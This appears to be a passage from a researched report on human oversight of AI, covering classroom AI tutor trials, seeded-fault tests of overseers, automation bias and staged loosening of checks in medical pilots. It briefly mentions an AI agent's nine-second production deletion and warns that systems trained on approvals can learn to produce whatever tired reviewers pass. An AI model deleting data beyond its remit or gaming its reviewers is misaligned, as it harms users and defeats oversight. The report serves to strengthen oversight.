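If the trial's drafts are a guide, removing message-by-message approval would mostly worsen the pacing of pupils' chats. In a class of 30, two chats per pupil with eight drafts each make 480 messages a lesson. At the trial's rates, fewer than one would contain an error of the kind the audit found, but tutors would change about 54 to improve the pacing. The trial used a model based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may do better on both.

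A school could handle much of the pacing with rules. The tutor could ask one follow-up question after a correct answer and then let the pupil go, whatever the reply. It could also alert the teacher after six or eight messages without progress, because teaching failures increase in longer conversations. One reason not to leave everything to rules is that, in one pair of trials described in NSSA's brief, 40 to 47 per cent of pupils left to work independently never used the AI platform.

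The teacher still has to choose whom to visit first. Gupta, Aleven and colleagues (2026) evaluated a policy in which human tutors approach lower-performing students without waiting for a request, while higher-performing students ask for help. The policy treats the groups differently because preliminary evidence suggests that lower performers benefit more from having a person involved. A school that adopts it should sort students by work they did without the AI. Otherwise, students who get the AI to give them answers will look like higher performers, and the teacher won't approach them.

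Pupils also need a way to challenge a wrong explanation. No More Marking points out that when a teacher makes a mistake at the board, two or three puzzled pupils usually raise their hands. In a private chat, only one pupil sees the mistake, and that pupil is there because they don't understand the topic. A teacher could have pupils compare their working in pairs and report any explanation they can't reconcile, which would give at least one more person a chance to notice the mistake.

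## Checking that students who use an AI tutor learn

An AI tutor can leave a pupil worse off even if all its messages are accurate and well paced, because the pupil may stop choosing methods and finding their own mistakes. A pupil who asks for a hint on every question for six weeks may be unable to start a problem alone, even though no single request or reply looks wrong.

Scores from exercises done with the tutor don't show how much a pupil has learned, because they combine what the pupil knows with the help the tutor gives. Suppose one pupil scores 9 out of 10 with the tutor but would score 5 without it, while a classmate who works alone scores 7. A dashboard of exercise scores would rank the weaker pupil higher.

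To find out what pupils have learned, a school has to test them without the AI. It also needs a comparison group that studied the same material without the tutor, because most pupils improve over a term anyway. And it should wait a few weeks before testing, since pupils can often repeat a method an hour after the lesson but forget it by the following month. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the trial in which tutors approved every message, had no such delay.

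### Better practice, worse test results

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They ran four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Türkiye, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results relative to the students who practised without AI.

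| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% more | No difference |

For example, if students without AI solved 30 practice problems, those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 44 and those with the guarded one about 68. If the students without AI then averaged 60 marks on the test, those who had used the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50 and those who had used the guarded one about 60.

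A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both chatbots worked. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded version largely prevented the harm, but although its users did much better in practice, they didn't do better on the test. Withholding answers may therefore stop a tutor from harming students' learning without improving it.

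But more restriction isn't always better. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke divided 334 university students preparing for an exam into three groups. One had only a textbook, one could use an AI tutor after reading alone for a while, and one could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores on average, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. These were adults with a reward for doing well, so the result may not carry over to 13-year-olds, but it is a reason to test whether a restriction helps.

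### Three trials with different results

Researchers reported three larger trials in 2026. To compare results from different tests, they use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary:

**effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores**

If the standard deviation is 15 marks, an effect of +0.26 SD is about 4 marks. The last row of the table converts each result into the rank, out of 100, that an average student would reach.

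| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | About 2,500 middle-school pupils in remedial maths | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Who got the AI | Half the classrooms in each school and grade | One or two of the three grades in each school | Students of 15 of the 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tool |
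| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Teacher's part | Planned and led each lesson | Supervised practice | Chose the course materials the tool could draw on |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Measure | Maths test by an outside company | District's regular maths test | Final course grades |
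| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
| Middling student moves from 50th to | 60th | 52nd or 53rd | 36th |

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that responds to students mostly with questions. The teacher introduced the topic, and pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes. The class then discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Teachers wrote the opening prompts and walked around the room to help pairs who were stuck.

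The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Pupils with higher starting scores gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation, so a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, which an ordinary school might not have. Google was testing its own product, though the company that scored the tests did not know which pupils had used it.

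*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 schools in Tennessee where pupils practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. Pupils practised in daily sessions they already had to attend, but asking the tutor for help was optional. Almost all of them tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

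The gains were about as large as those Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low therefore think most of the benefit came from structured practice. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, pupils didn't message it noticeably more.

**Maryland.** *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested a study assistant in autumn 2025, before any university-wide release. Besides the lower grades, recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades across all courses, including those paired only with a similar course, is 0.29 SD, but this estimate is less certain statistically. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

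The assistant itself seems unlikely to have caused the whole 0.29 SD loss, because only 15 per cent of students used it. Their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 SD on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3 per cent. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection and adds that only two instructors had the assistant in tutor mode at the end of the semester, while the others had left it giving direct answers.

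Instructors may have taught or graded differently once they had the assistant, or the two groups of 15 instructors may have differed by chance. Final grades are also less consistent than a common test, and they may include marks for the activities that students skipped. The trial is a good reason to delay a wider release, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students.

### Whether teacher direction explains the difference

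Results seem to be better when teachers give more direction. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the AI and their pupils gained, while students in Maryland could ignore it and did worse. Direction could plausibly matter because a teacher who assigns a task that uses the AI decides that pupils will use it, and for what purpose.

But the trials also differed in country, age, subject, length, AI model, measure of success and what the comparison group did. An extra hour of structured practice may help students more in a school with few qualified teachers than in a Tennessee school that already has practice software. Even in Sierra Leone, the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the rest of the lesson. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but no class had the pair work, prepared questions and discussion without the AI.

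Other studies have had mixed results. Li, Bray and colleagues (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, including practice tutors and role-plays. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.59. This makes it unlikely that AI is just unsuited to university students. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes, but they didn't test a centrally designed tool, so the AI might have helped no matter who designed it.

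Pupils may also use an AI tutor more when teachers assign work on it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, in which teachers in Arizona assigned problems on an AI maths site called Goblins. About half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, a far higher share than is usual for such software. Those pupils scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they may already have been more motivated.

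More use doesn't guarantee learning, however. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), in-person tutors encouraged young children to use an AI reading platform. Use rose by one to four minutes a week, but results did not improve. The tutors were there to keep children engaged and did not teach, so the study is stronger evidence against encouragement alone than against planned lessons.

A trial could settle the question with four groups: planned lessons with and without AI, and ordinary lessons with and without free access to AI. The added value of direction would then be:

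**(planned with AI − planned without AI) − (free access to AI − ordinary lessons)**

Until someone runs that trial, a school can reasonably plan lessons around an AI tutor so that students use it, but the school shouldn't expect the gains seen in Sierra Leone.

Another option is to require pupils to use the tutor at the right moment. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, some of whom had to work with the AI after making a mistake. The AI helped pupils get the next question right, but the effects on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. The best delayed results came when the AI was part of the practice routine, and even then they were mainly on material pupils had already practised.

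### What England's standards require

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025. On January 19, 2026, it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards as a whole are mainly for suppliers, but schools can use them to choose a product.

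A supplier can check many of the requirements with scripted conversations before release, but others depend on how pupils and teachers behave over weeks. The division in the last two columns is a suggestion and does not come from the standards.

| Area | Main requirements | Supplier can check before release | Needs classroom evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive development | Hints before answers, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt | Whether repeated requests for the answer still get hints | Whether pupils make real attempts and can later work alone |
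| Emotional and social development | No suggestion that the product has feelings, time limits, alerts about signs of dependence | Wording of replies, and whether a pupil can get round the limit | Whether pupils become attached to it or stop asking classmates |
| Mental health | Recognise distress, direct the pupil to human help, alert the school's safeguarding lead | Replies to sample messages written with specialists | How many real cases it misses, and whether staff act on alerts |
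| Manipulation | No flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt or tricks to prolong use | Replies to wrong answers and to pupils who try to leave | Whether pupils believe wrong explanations or stay too long |
| Monitoring | Logs of prompts and replies, and reports to teachers on each pupil's use | Whether logs are complete and alerts reach the right person | Whether teachers understand the reports and have time to act |
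| Testing | Trials with varied, realistic users, and safety tests of every new version | Almost all of it | Whether the test users resembled this school's pupils |

Checks before release can't fully test the rule about genuine attempts. A supplier can confirm that the tutor withholds a solution until the pupil has typed something, but not that pupils will make a real attempt rather than type "idk". Scripted checks should also include long conversations, because Hazra and colleagues found far more teaching failures in them than in single replies.

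A product could follow the rule fully without helping students learn. The guarded chatbot in Türkiye gave hints and withheld answers, much as the standards call for, and its users did no better on the test than students without AI. Under the standards, developers should also have experts monitor the product's effect on learners, and should publish a plan with outcome measures and review dates. Developers choose the measures, so a school should ask whether any of them is a delayed test without AI.

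Under the standards, products should also report cognitive offloading, which means getting the tool to do the thinking. Signs include clicking to reveal a full solution or pasting in an answer. Teachers need to compare this figure with how much each student used the tutor. Ten requests for a solution in 200 exercises are less worrying than ten in 12, and a student who made no requests may never have opened the tutor, like most of the students in Maryland.

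Some requirements could make a tutor less appealing. The Goblins site let pupils talk to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher, which Liu thinks encouraged them to use the site. England's standards advise against avatars that suggest a personality, except in short tasks that need them, such as a language role-play. This caution is understandable given the risk of emotional dependence, but none of these studies measured whether the avatar did harm or how much less pupils would use the site without it.

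### Agency as well as test scores

An AI tutor could raise scores while taking decisions away from pupils and teachers. If the software chose every exercise, decided when a pupil needed help and chose what the teacher covered next, the pupil would get no practice at planning revision, and the teacher might not be able to explain or change the lesson.

In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) argue that agency is at stake, by which they mean the capacity to make informed choices and exert meaningful control. Their report comes from a June 2025 workshop of researchers, so it presents arguments and does not test any product. They want pupils to learn when to trust an AI's answer and when to challenge it, and they want teachers to be able to adapt or override what the system produces. They consider oversight necessary for this but not sufficient.

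Oversight can also reduce pupils' agency. Viberg and colleagues warn about excessive monitoring, and England's standards require logs of every prompt. A pupil who knows a teacher may read everything might hesitate to ask a question that seems stupid. A school can limit this effect by telling pupils who reads the logs and why, and by reading a sample instead of every conversation.

One reasonable objection is that pupils often choose badly. Many in Tennessee made mistakes and didn't ask for help that was one click away. That is a good argument for requiring an attempt or a follow-up question, but not for making every decision for them. Pupils could still choose which hint to ask for, and teachers could still switch a rule off for a pupil who doesn't need it.

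### A plan for one term

A school can run a useful check with four classes and two topics. Each class studies one topic with the tutor and the other without it, so no pupil spends the whole term without the tutor and the school doesn't need perfectly matched classes.

| When | What the school does |
|---|---|
| Before term | Picks two topics that don't depend on each other, such as equations and angles, and writes a paper test for each. Asks the supplier for its evidence on the English standards. Tries the tutor on typical mistakes. Tells parents and pupils about the data it will collect. |
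| Week 1 | Tests all pupils on both topics without AI. Draws lots to put two classes in group 1 and two in group 2. |
| Weeks 2–4 | Teaches equations. Group 1 practises with the tutor and group 2 with ordinary exercises, for the same amount of time. |
| Weeks 5–7 | Teaches angles. The groups swap. |
| Week 8 | Tests equations on paper, four weeks after the topic ended. |
| Week 11 | Tests angles on paper, after the same delay. Asks pupils to mark the questions where they would have wanted help, and compares that with their mistakes. |
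| Week 12 | Compares the results and decides what to do next term. |

In weeks 2 to 7, teachers should set one short question a week for students to answer without AI, and read a few transcripts. If a class using the tutor suddenly can't do the weekly question, the teacher should step in before week 8. Teachers should also note whether they could override the tutor and how often they did.

The tutor's effect is the average of its advantage on the two topics. In this invented example, group 1 is slightly stronger at maths.

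| Delayed test | Group 1 | Group 2 | With tutor minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 64 (tutor) | 58 | +6 |
| Angles | 61 | 57 (tutor) | −4 |
| **Average** | | | **+1** |

A school that tested only equations would have reported a gain of 6 marks, most of which came from having the stronger group.

With 120 pupils, a standard deviation of 15 marks and a correlation of 0.7 between pupils' two scores, the margin of error would be about 2 marks either way. The true margin is wider because pupils in a class share a teacher. The check could probably detect a loss as large as Maryland's (5 to 6 marks here), but not a gain like Tennessee's (about 1 mark). The example's result of +1 is therefore compatible with no effect.

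The swap could make the tutor look better than it is if pupils come to depend on it. Group 1 might struggle with angles after losing the tutor, which would lower the score without it. To detect this, the school can check whether group 1 improved less on angles since week 1 than its earlier results would suggest. The school would need another test the next term to detect dependence that takes longer than three weeks to develop.

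If pupils did clearly worse with the tutor, the school should stop using it for that kind of work and look in the transcripts for the reason. If there was no clear difference, it should check how much pupils used the tutor, because results from pupils who barely opened it are weak evidence of how well it teaches. If pupils did better, the school should look separately at those who scored lowest in week 1 before giving the tutor to everyone, since the weaker pupils in Sierra Leone gained much less than the average.

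## Measuring whether oversight works and deciding when to loosen it

A school can find out what pupils have learned by testing them without the AI tutor. A company can find out what an overseer catches only by showing that person some faults and counting how many they stop.

An approval log records only that someone clicked "approve". In Anthropic's 1,053-person study, people had to approve or reject every dangerous command, and they approved most of them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that official guidance and software makers keep telling users to "review" and "double-check" an AI system's work, but give them almost no means of doing it well.

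When harm is rare, a clean safety record is weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 destructive commands a week, and one in 1,000 is harmful. About one harmful command would then come up each year, so even an engineer who approved everything would have a 35 per cent chance of a year without an incident.

### What to measure

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where specialists in AI, psychology, philosophy and law discussed how to evaluate oversight. Their suggested measures range from an organisation's costs to the overseer's mental workload. Five measures are useful in nearly every deployment:

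| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful actions blocked ÷ harmful actions shown | Someone who blocks everything scores 100 per cent |
| False alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked ÷ harmless actions shown | Someone who approves everything scores zero |
| Time to intervene | Time from the first visible sign until the system stops or changes course | A good average can include some very slow cases |
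| Workload | Decisions per hour, time spent on each, and how both change over a shift | Fast decisions may mean easy cases or careless reading |
| Outcome after intervention | Harm with the overseer compared with harm without | Rare harms take a long time to count |

The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose a company plants 40 harmful commands among 4,000 ordinary ones, and its engineer blocks 30 of the harmful commands and 120 of the ordinary ones. The catch rate is 75 per cent and the false alarm rate is 3 per cent. But if one command in 1,000 is harmful in normal use, the engineer will block about 40 harmless commands for every harmful one, and colleagues will probably start asking for quicker approvals.

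Average response time is not enough to measure oversight, because the harm happens in the slow cases. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If engineers typically reacted in six seconds but one in five took twenty, the slower responses would come too late to prevent a similar deletion. A more useful measure is the share of interventions that come before the harm would have occurred.

An overseer can also act promptly and make things worse. An engineer may halt a database change halfway through, or a tutor may replace a good question with the full answer. A company can detect this by comparing the AI system's performance with and without oversight, one of the measures in the Dagstuhl report. If removing the overseer is too dangerous, the company can use a copy of the system or a simulator.

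Workload figures can show warning signs between tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work gets more complicated. They also suggest tracking how often overseers disagree with the AI. Fewer disagreements might mean the overseer has stopped reading or the AI has improved. Planted faults can help distinguish between these explanations, because they don't get easier or rarer when the AI improves.

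### How to plant a fault

A seeded fault is a known error that somebody inserts on purpose, without real effect, to measure the catch rate. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. A company could run such a test in eight steps:

1. **Choose faults from real cases.** Past incidents and near misses are a good source. Include some subtle ones, such as the right command with the wrong database name.
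2. **Make the fault harmless whatever the overseer does.** Software that the overseer does not control should discard the planted item even after a yes. Check that this works before involving anyone.
3. **Tell overseers that tests happen, but not when.** One named person should know the schedule and be able to cancel a test, for example during a real emergency.
4. **Insert the faults at random times.** They should arrive through the usual channel, including at busy moments and at the end of a shift.
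5. **Record the response.** Note whether the overseer blocked the fault, how long it took and what they did next. Count the ordinary items they blocked in the same period.
6. **Tell the overseer straight afterwards.** Otherwise, an engineer who blocked a planted deletion may spend the afternoon looking for its cause.
7. **Keep the results out of the AI's training data.** Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired overseers can end up training a system to produce whatever tired people approve.
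8. **Act on the misses.** One person's misses may call for a break, a change of task or retraining. If several people miss the same fault, the prompt probably needs redesigning.

The details depend on what the overseer can see and do:

| | Coding agent | Factory robot | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded fault | A permission prompt to delete a table of production customers | An unannounced alert that somebody is inside the cell | A draft that contains a wrong step or gives away the answer |
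| Why it is harmless | The command does nothing, even after a yes | The cell is empty and locked, and the robot carries a light dummy part | The software discards the draft, and the chat is a replay with no pupil waiting |
| What counts as a catch | The engineer refuses, and also refuses a reworded version | A worker stops the robot in time, and nobody restarts it before checking the cell | The tutor corrects the flaw itself and not just the wording |
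| Main difficulty | Production prompts may be rare, so results come slowly | The stop may make the robot fall | Tutors may recognise a replayed chat |

The robot drill can show what people do in the minute after the robot stops, such as whether they reset it too soon. It can't show that a worker would prevent a fall, because nobody reacts that fast. Each drill puts the robot through a real stop, so engineers should first have tested that stop on a harness.

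### How many faults to plant

If an overseer's true catch rate is p, the chance of catching all n planted faults is:

**chance of catching every fault = pⁿ**

An overseer with a catch rate of 90 per cent has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, chance of catching all of 29 faults. An overseer who catches 29 out of 29 has therefore shown a catch rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 28 faults, the chance is 5.2 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit. The table gives the number of faults needed for other catch rates and for cases where the overseer misses a few.

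| Catch rate to show | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

This test is strict, because even someone who catches 98 per cent of faults has only a 56 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. A company that expects an occasional miss should plan for 46 or 61 faults from the start, because adding faults after each miss until the result looks good would overstate the confidence.

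Poor oversight shows up much sooner. An overseer who catches half of all faults has a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one of the first five.

Running 30 trials on one engineer, with one planted command every fortnight, would take more than a year. Ten engineers tested at the same rate could complete 30 trials in six weeks, but the result would be a team average and a poor measure of any one engineer. Each would have only three trials, and an engineer who misses three faults in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all three.

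### Realism, alertness and consent

A seeded-fault test measures how well people catch faults like the planted ones. If every planted command deletes a table, engineers will learn to look for deletions and may overlook a command that sends customer data to a stranger. A second expert should therefore recheck a random sample of approved items, which may contain errors that nobody thought to plant.

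The test also changes the behaviour it measures. People look harder when they expect a test, and faults are easier to spot when they are common. If real harmful commands come once a year and planted ones every week, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than it would be without the tests. This is a serious problem for a one-off study but less so for a permanent programme, where the extra alertness is part of the protection. The company can't assume that the catch rate would last if it stopped planting faults.

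Overseers should agree to the tests in advance and know who will see the results. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Such reuse could also distort the measure, because an engineer whose bonus depended on the catch rate would have good reason to refuse anything unfamiliar.

### How overseeing can weaken the overseer

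An overseer who passes a test may fail it months later. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that relying on AI weakens the abilities people need to check it. They draw on research into automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong) and the loss of skills people no longer practise.

Automation bias can affect experts from the first day. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays along with advice that was sometimes wrong. The wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. So part of the problem may be deference to advice in general.

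The most direct evidence of skill loss in the review comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

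The drop is worrying, but the study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed. The doctors were using AI as an aid, which differs from supervising a system that acts by itself. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that those people would miss more errors.

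Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Their reply is plausible, but it rests mostly on research about other kinds of automation and on users' own reports. A company can check its own overseers by asking them to do the underlying job without AI two or three times a year. A database engineer, for example, could write and check a migration by hand.

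### Which remedies have been tested

Some of the remedies in the review have experimental support. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People tended to like these designs less. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures after doing the task by hand for a while. These experiments used other tasks and can't show whether an engineer's catch rate would fall over a year.

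Other ideas come from people who tried overseeing an AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with a total of 12 people with marking experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into "old habits of grading exams".

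The participants then designed software they would rather use. Some removed the "accept" button beside each test because it made them feel they should mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and others put borderline cases together so that an overseer could save a student from failing unfairly. One participant who focused on preventing unfair fails found the work more meaningful than the rest of the group did. But an overseer who checked only for unfair fails would miss students who had passed by mistake, so overseers still need to check a random sample.

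Whether to remove the button depends on the overseer's job. If a person has to check every item, the software should require a decision on each one, as in FeedbackWriter, where instructors must confirm every comment before a student sees it. A button beside every item is a distraction when the overseer is looking for patterns in a sample.

| Remedy | Proposed by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Mitchell and colleagues | Reduced reliance on wrong advice in experiments |
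| Alternate between supervising and doing the job | Mitchell and colleagues | Improved monitoring in an experiment that predates current AI |
| Plant known errors | Mitchell and colleagues | Long used in baggage screening, but little tested with AI agents |
| Practise regularly without AI | Mitchell and colleagues | Plausible, given the colonoscopy study |
| Track whether overseers ask fewer questions when more is at stake | Mitchell and colleagues | A new proposal, not yet tested |
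| Remove the "accept" button and group important cases | Faas and colleagues | Paper designs, not yet tested |
| Show the reason for an alert and the possible responses before a person takes over | Langer and colleagues | A seminar proposal, not yet tested |

### Two ways to reduce human checks

One way to reduce checking is in stages, as Utah is doing with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the one-year pilot, run by the company Nolla Health. The system serves only adults, does not treat severe acne, and can prescribe only from a set of approved topical treatments.

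For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. Reviewing afterwards makes sense here because a doctor can usually stop an unsuitable cream the next day, before it does lasting harm. It would make much less sense for a drug that could cause serious harm with the first dose.

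Two other Utah pilots, Legion Health's and Doctronic's, only renew existing prescriptions but have longer stages than Nolla's. In both, doctors check the first 250 cases beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (for Legion Health) and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (for Doctronic). Longer stages may make sense for Doctronic even though starting a treatment requires more judgement than renewing one. Its list of 191 drugs includes psychiatric medication, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and a mistake with one of those could be much more serious than a mistake with an acne cream.

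The number of patients is not evidence of safety by itself. If doctors find no errors in n prescriptions, the 3/n bound used for accident-free miles applies here too, but it has to allow for the doctors' catch rate, q:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × q)**

If reviewers catch every bad prescription, finding none in 100 cases puts the error rate below about 3 per cent, and finding none in 500 puts it below 0.6 per cent. If they catch only 60 per cent, those limits rise to 5 and 1 per cent. Utah would therefore learn more from each stage if somebody also planted flawed prescriptions in the doctors' queue to measure how many they catch.

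Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Like tutors' approval rates, this figure depends on how carefully the clinicians looked. Even at this rate, there could be several disagreements in the first 100 patients, and someone has to decide which are errors and which are matters of preference.

The other way is to compare the reduced checking with the old arrangement in a randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan for risk and most scans then went to only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-supported readings detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two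 radiologists, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the AI-supported system cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, some of which the readers had probably missed. These were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. This outcome matters because a radiologist who clears a scan can't know at the time whether that was a mistake. Utah's staged design has no comparison group, so it can show how often doctors object to a prescription but not whether patients fare better or worse than they would with a doctor. Its 500 acne patients are also too few to rule out rare harms, since even 106,000 women were too few to settle a difference in a rare outcome.

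The Swedish trial is good evidence for replacing the second radiologist on most scans, but not for removing the first, because a radiologist still read every scan.

### When to take a step, and when to go back

Before an organisation moves from approving actions to reviewing them afterwards, it should know that reviewers can undo a typical error in time. The error rate, adjusted for the share of errors reviewers have been measured to catch, should also be below a limit set in advance. Before moving from full review to a sample, the organisation should also consider how quickly the sample would reveal a new problem.

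Suppose a doctor checks 20 random prescriptions a week and recognises every error in them. If a fault begins to affect 5 per cent of prescriptions, the doctor has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within three weeks. If the fault affects 1 per cent, reaching the same chance takes about 15 weeks. With 500 prescriptions a week, about 75 patients would have had a bad prescription by then. An organisation that considers this too many needs a larger sample or should keep reviewing all of the riskiest cases.

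Tightening oversight should take less evidence than loosening it, because trusting a system too much can hurt someone, which is worse than losing some time to unnecessary checks. For example, a company could restore the earlier checks whenever an overseer misses at least two of the last ten seeded faults. In any batch of ten, an overseer who catches 95 per cent of faults would trigger this rule by chance about 9 per cent of the time, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 70 per cent would trigger it about 85 per cent of the time.

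Some events should restore the checks without any calculation, including a serious injury or loss, a new version of the AI, and a new group of users or type of task. A change of overseer should also restart the seeded-fault tests, since the old results measured the previous overseer's performance.

The organisation also has to decide who can order a return to closer oversight. Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Office of AI Policy declined to suspend the pilot, finding that it was "operating safely at the standard of care". The state's reply is reasonable while a doctor reviews every refill, but it will be much less convincing once the pilot moves to later stages.

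For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so the conditions for returning to stricter oversight are best included at the start, when the company still wants approval. The agreement also provides for outside auditors vetted by the state. They could be especially useful because Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot and so has an interest in its success.

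The table suggests conditions for one step in each of the three main deployments.

| Step | Evidence needed first | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent:** stop asking an engineer about deletions that a backup can restore | The automated reviewer blocks 59 of 59 seeded deletions, and engineers restore the backup successfully in a test | A failed restore, two misses in ten seeded deletions, or a new model |
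| **Factory robot:** replace the worker beside the cell with a remote overseer, keeping all barriers | The remote overseer responds in time in 29 of 29 drills, and the automatic stops pass their own tests | A fall, a late response, a lost video link, or new balancing software |
| **Maths tutor:** read a sample of messages instead of approving each one | Other teachers find few flaws in a random sample of approved drafts, and pupils do no worse on a delayed test without AI | A harmful message, a fall in unaided scores, or a new model or age group |

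## Whether one oversight standard can cover every domain

The coding agent, the robot and the tutor each need different evidence before anyone loosens their oversight. Whether one standard can cover all three depends on whether it would set the same goal, require the same measurements or prescribe the same mechanism for each.

### Goal, measurements and mechanism

A common goal is the easiest to agree on, because few people would dispute that somebody should be able to prevent or limit serious harm from an AI system, whether it deletes records or carries parts across a factory. But the goal doesn't determine which safeguards are adequate. A company with a tested backup could claim to meet it, and so could one whose tired engineer approves every command. The goal's main use is to let a regulator ask any company what the worst outcome would be and who could prevent it.

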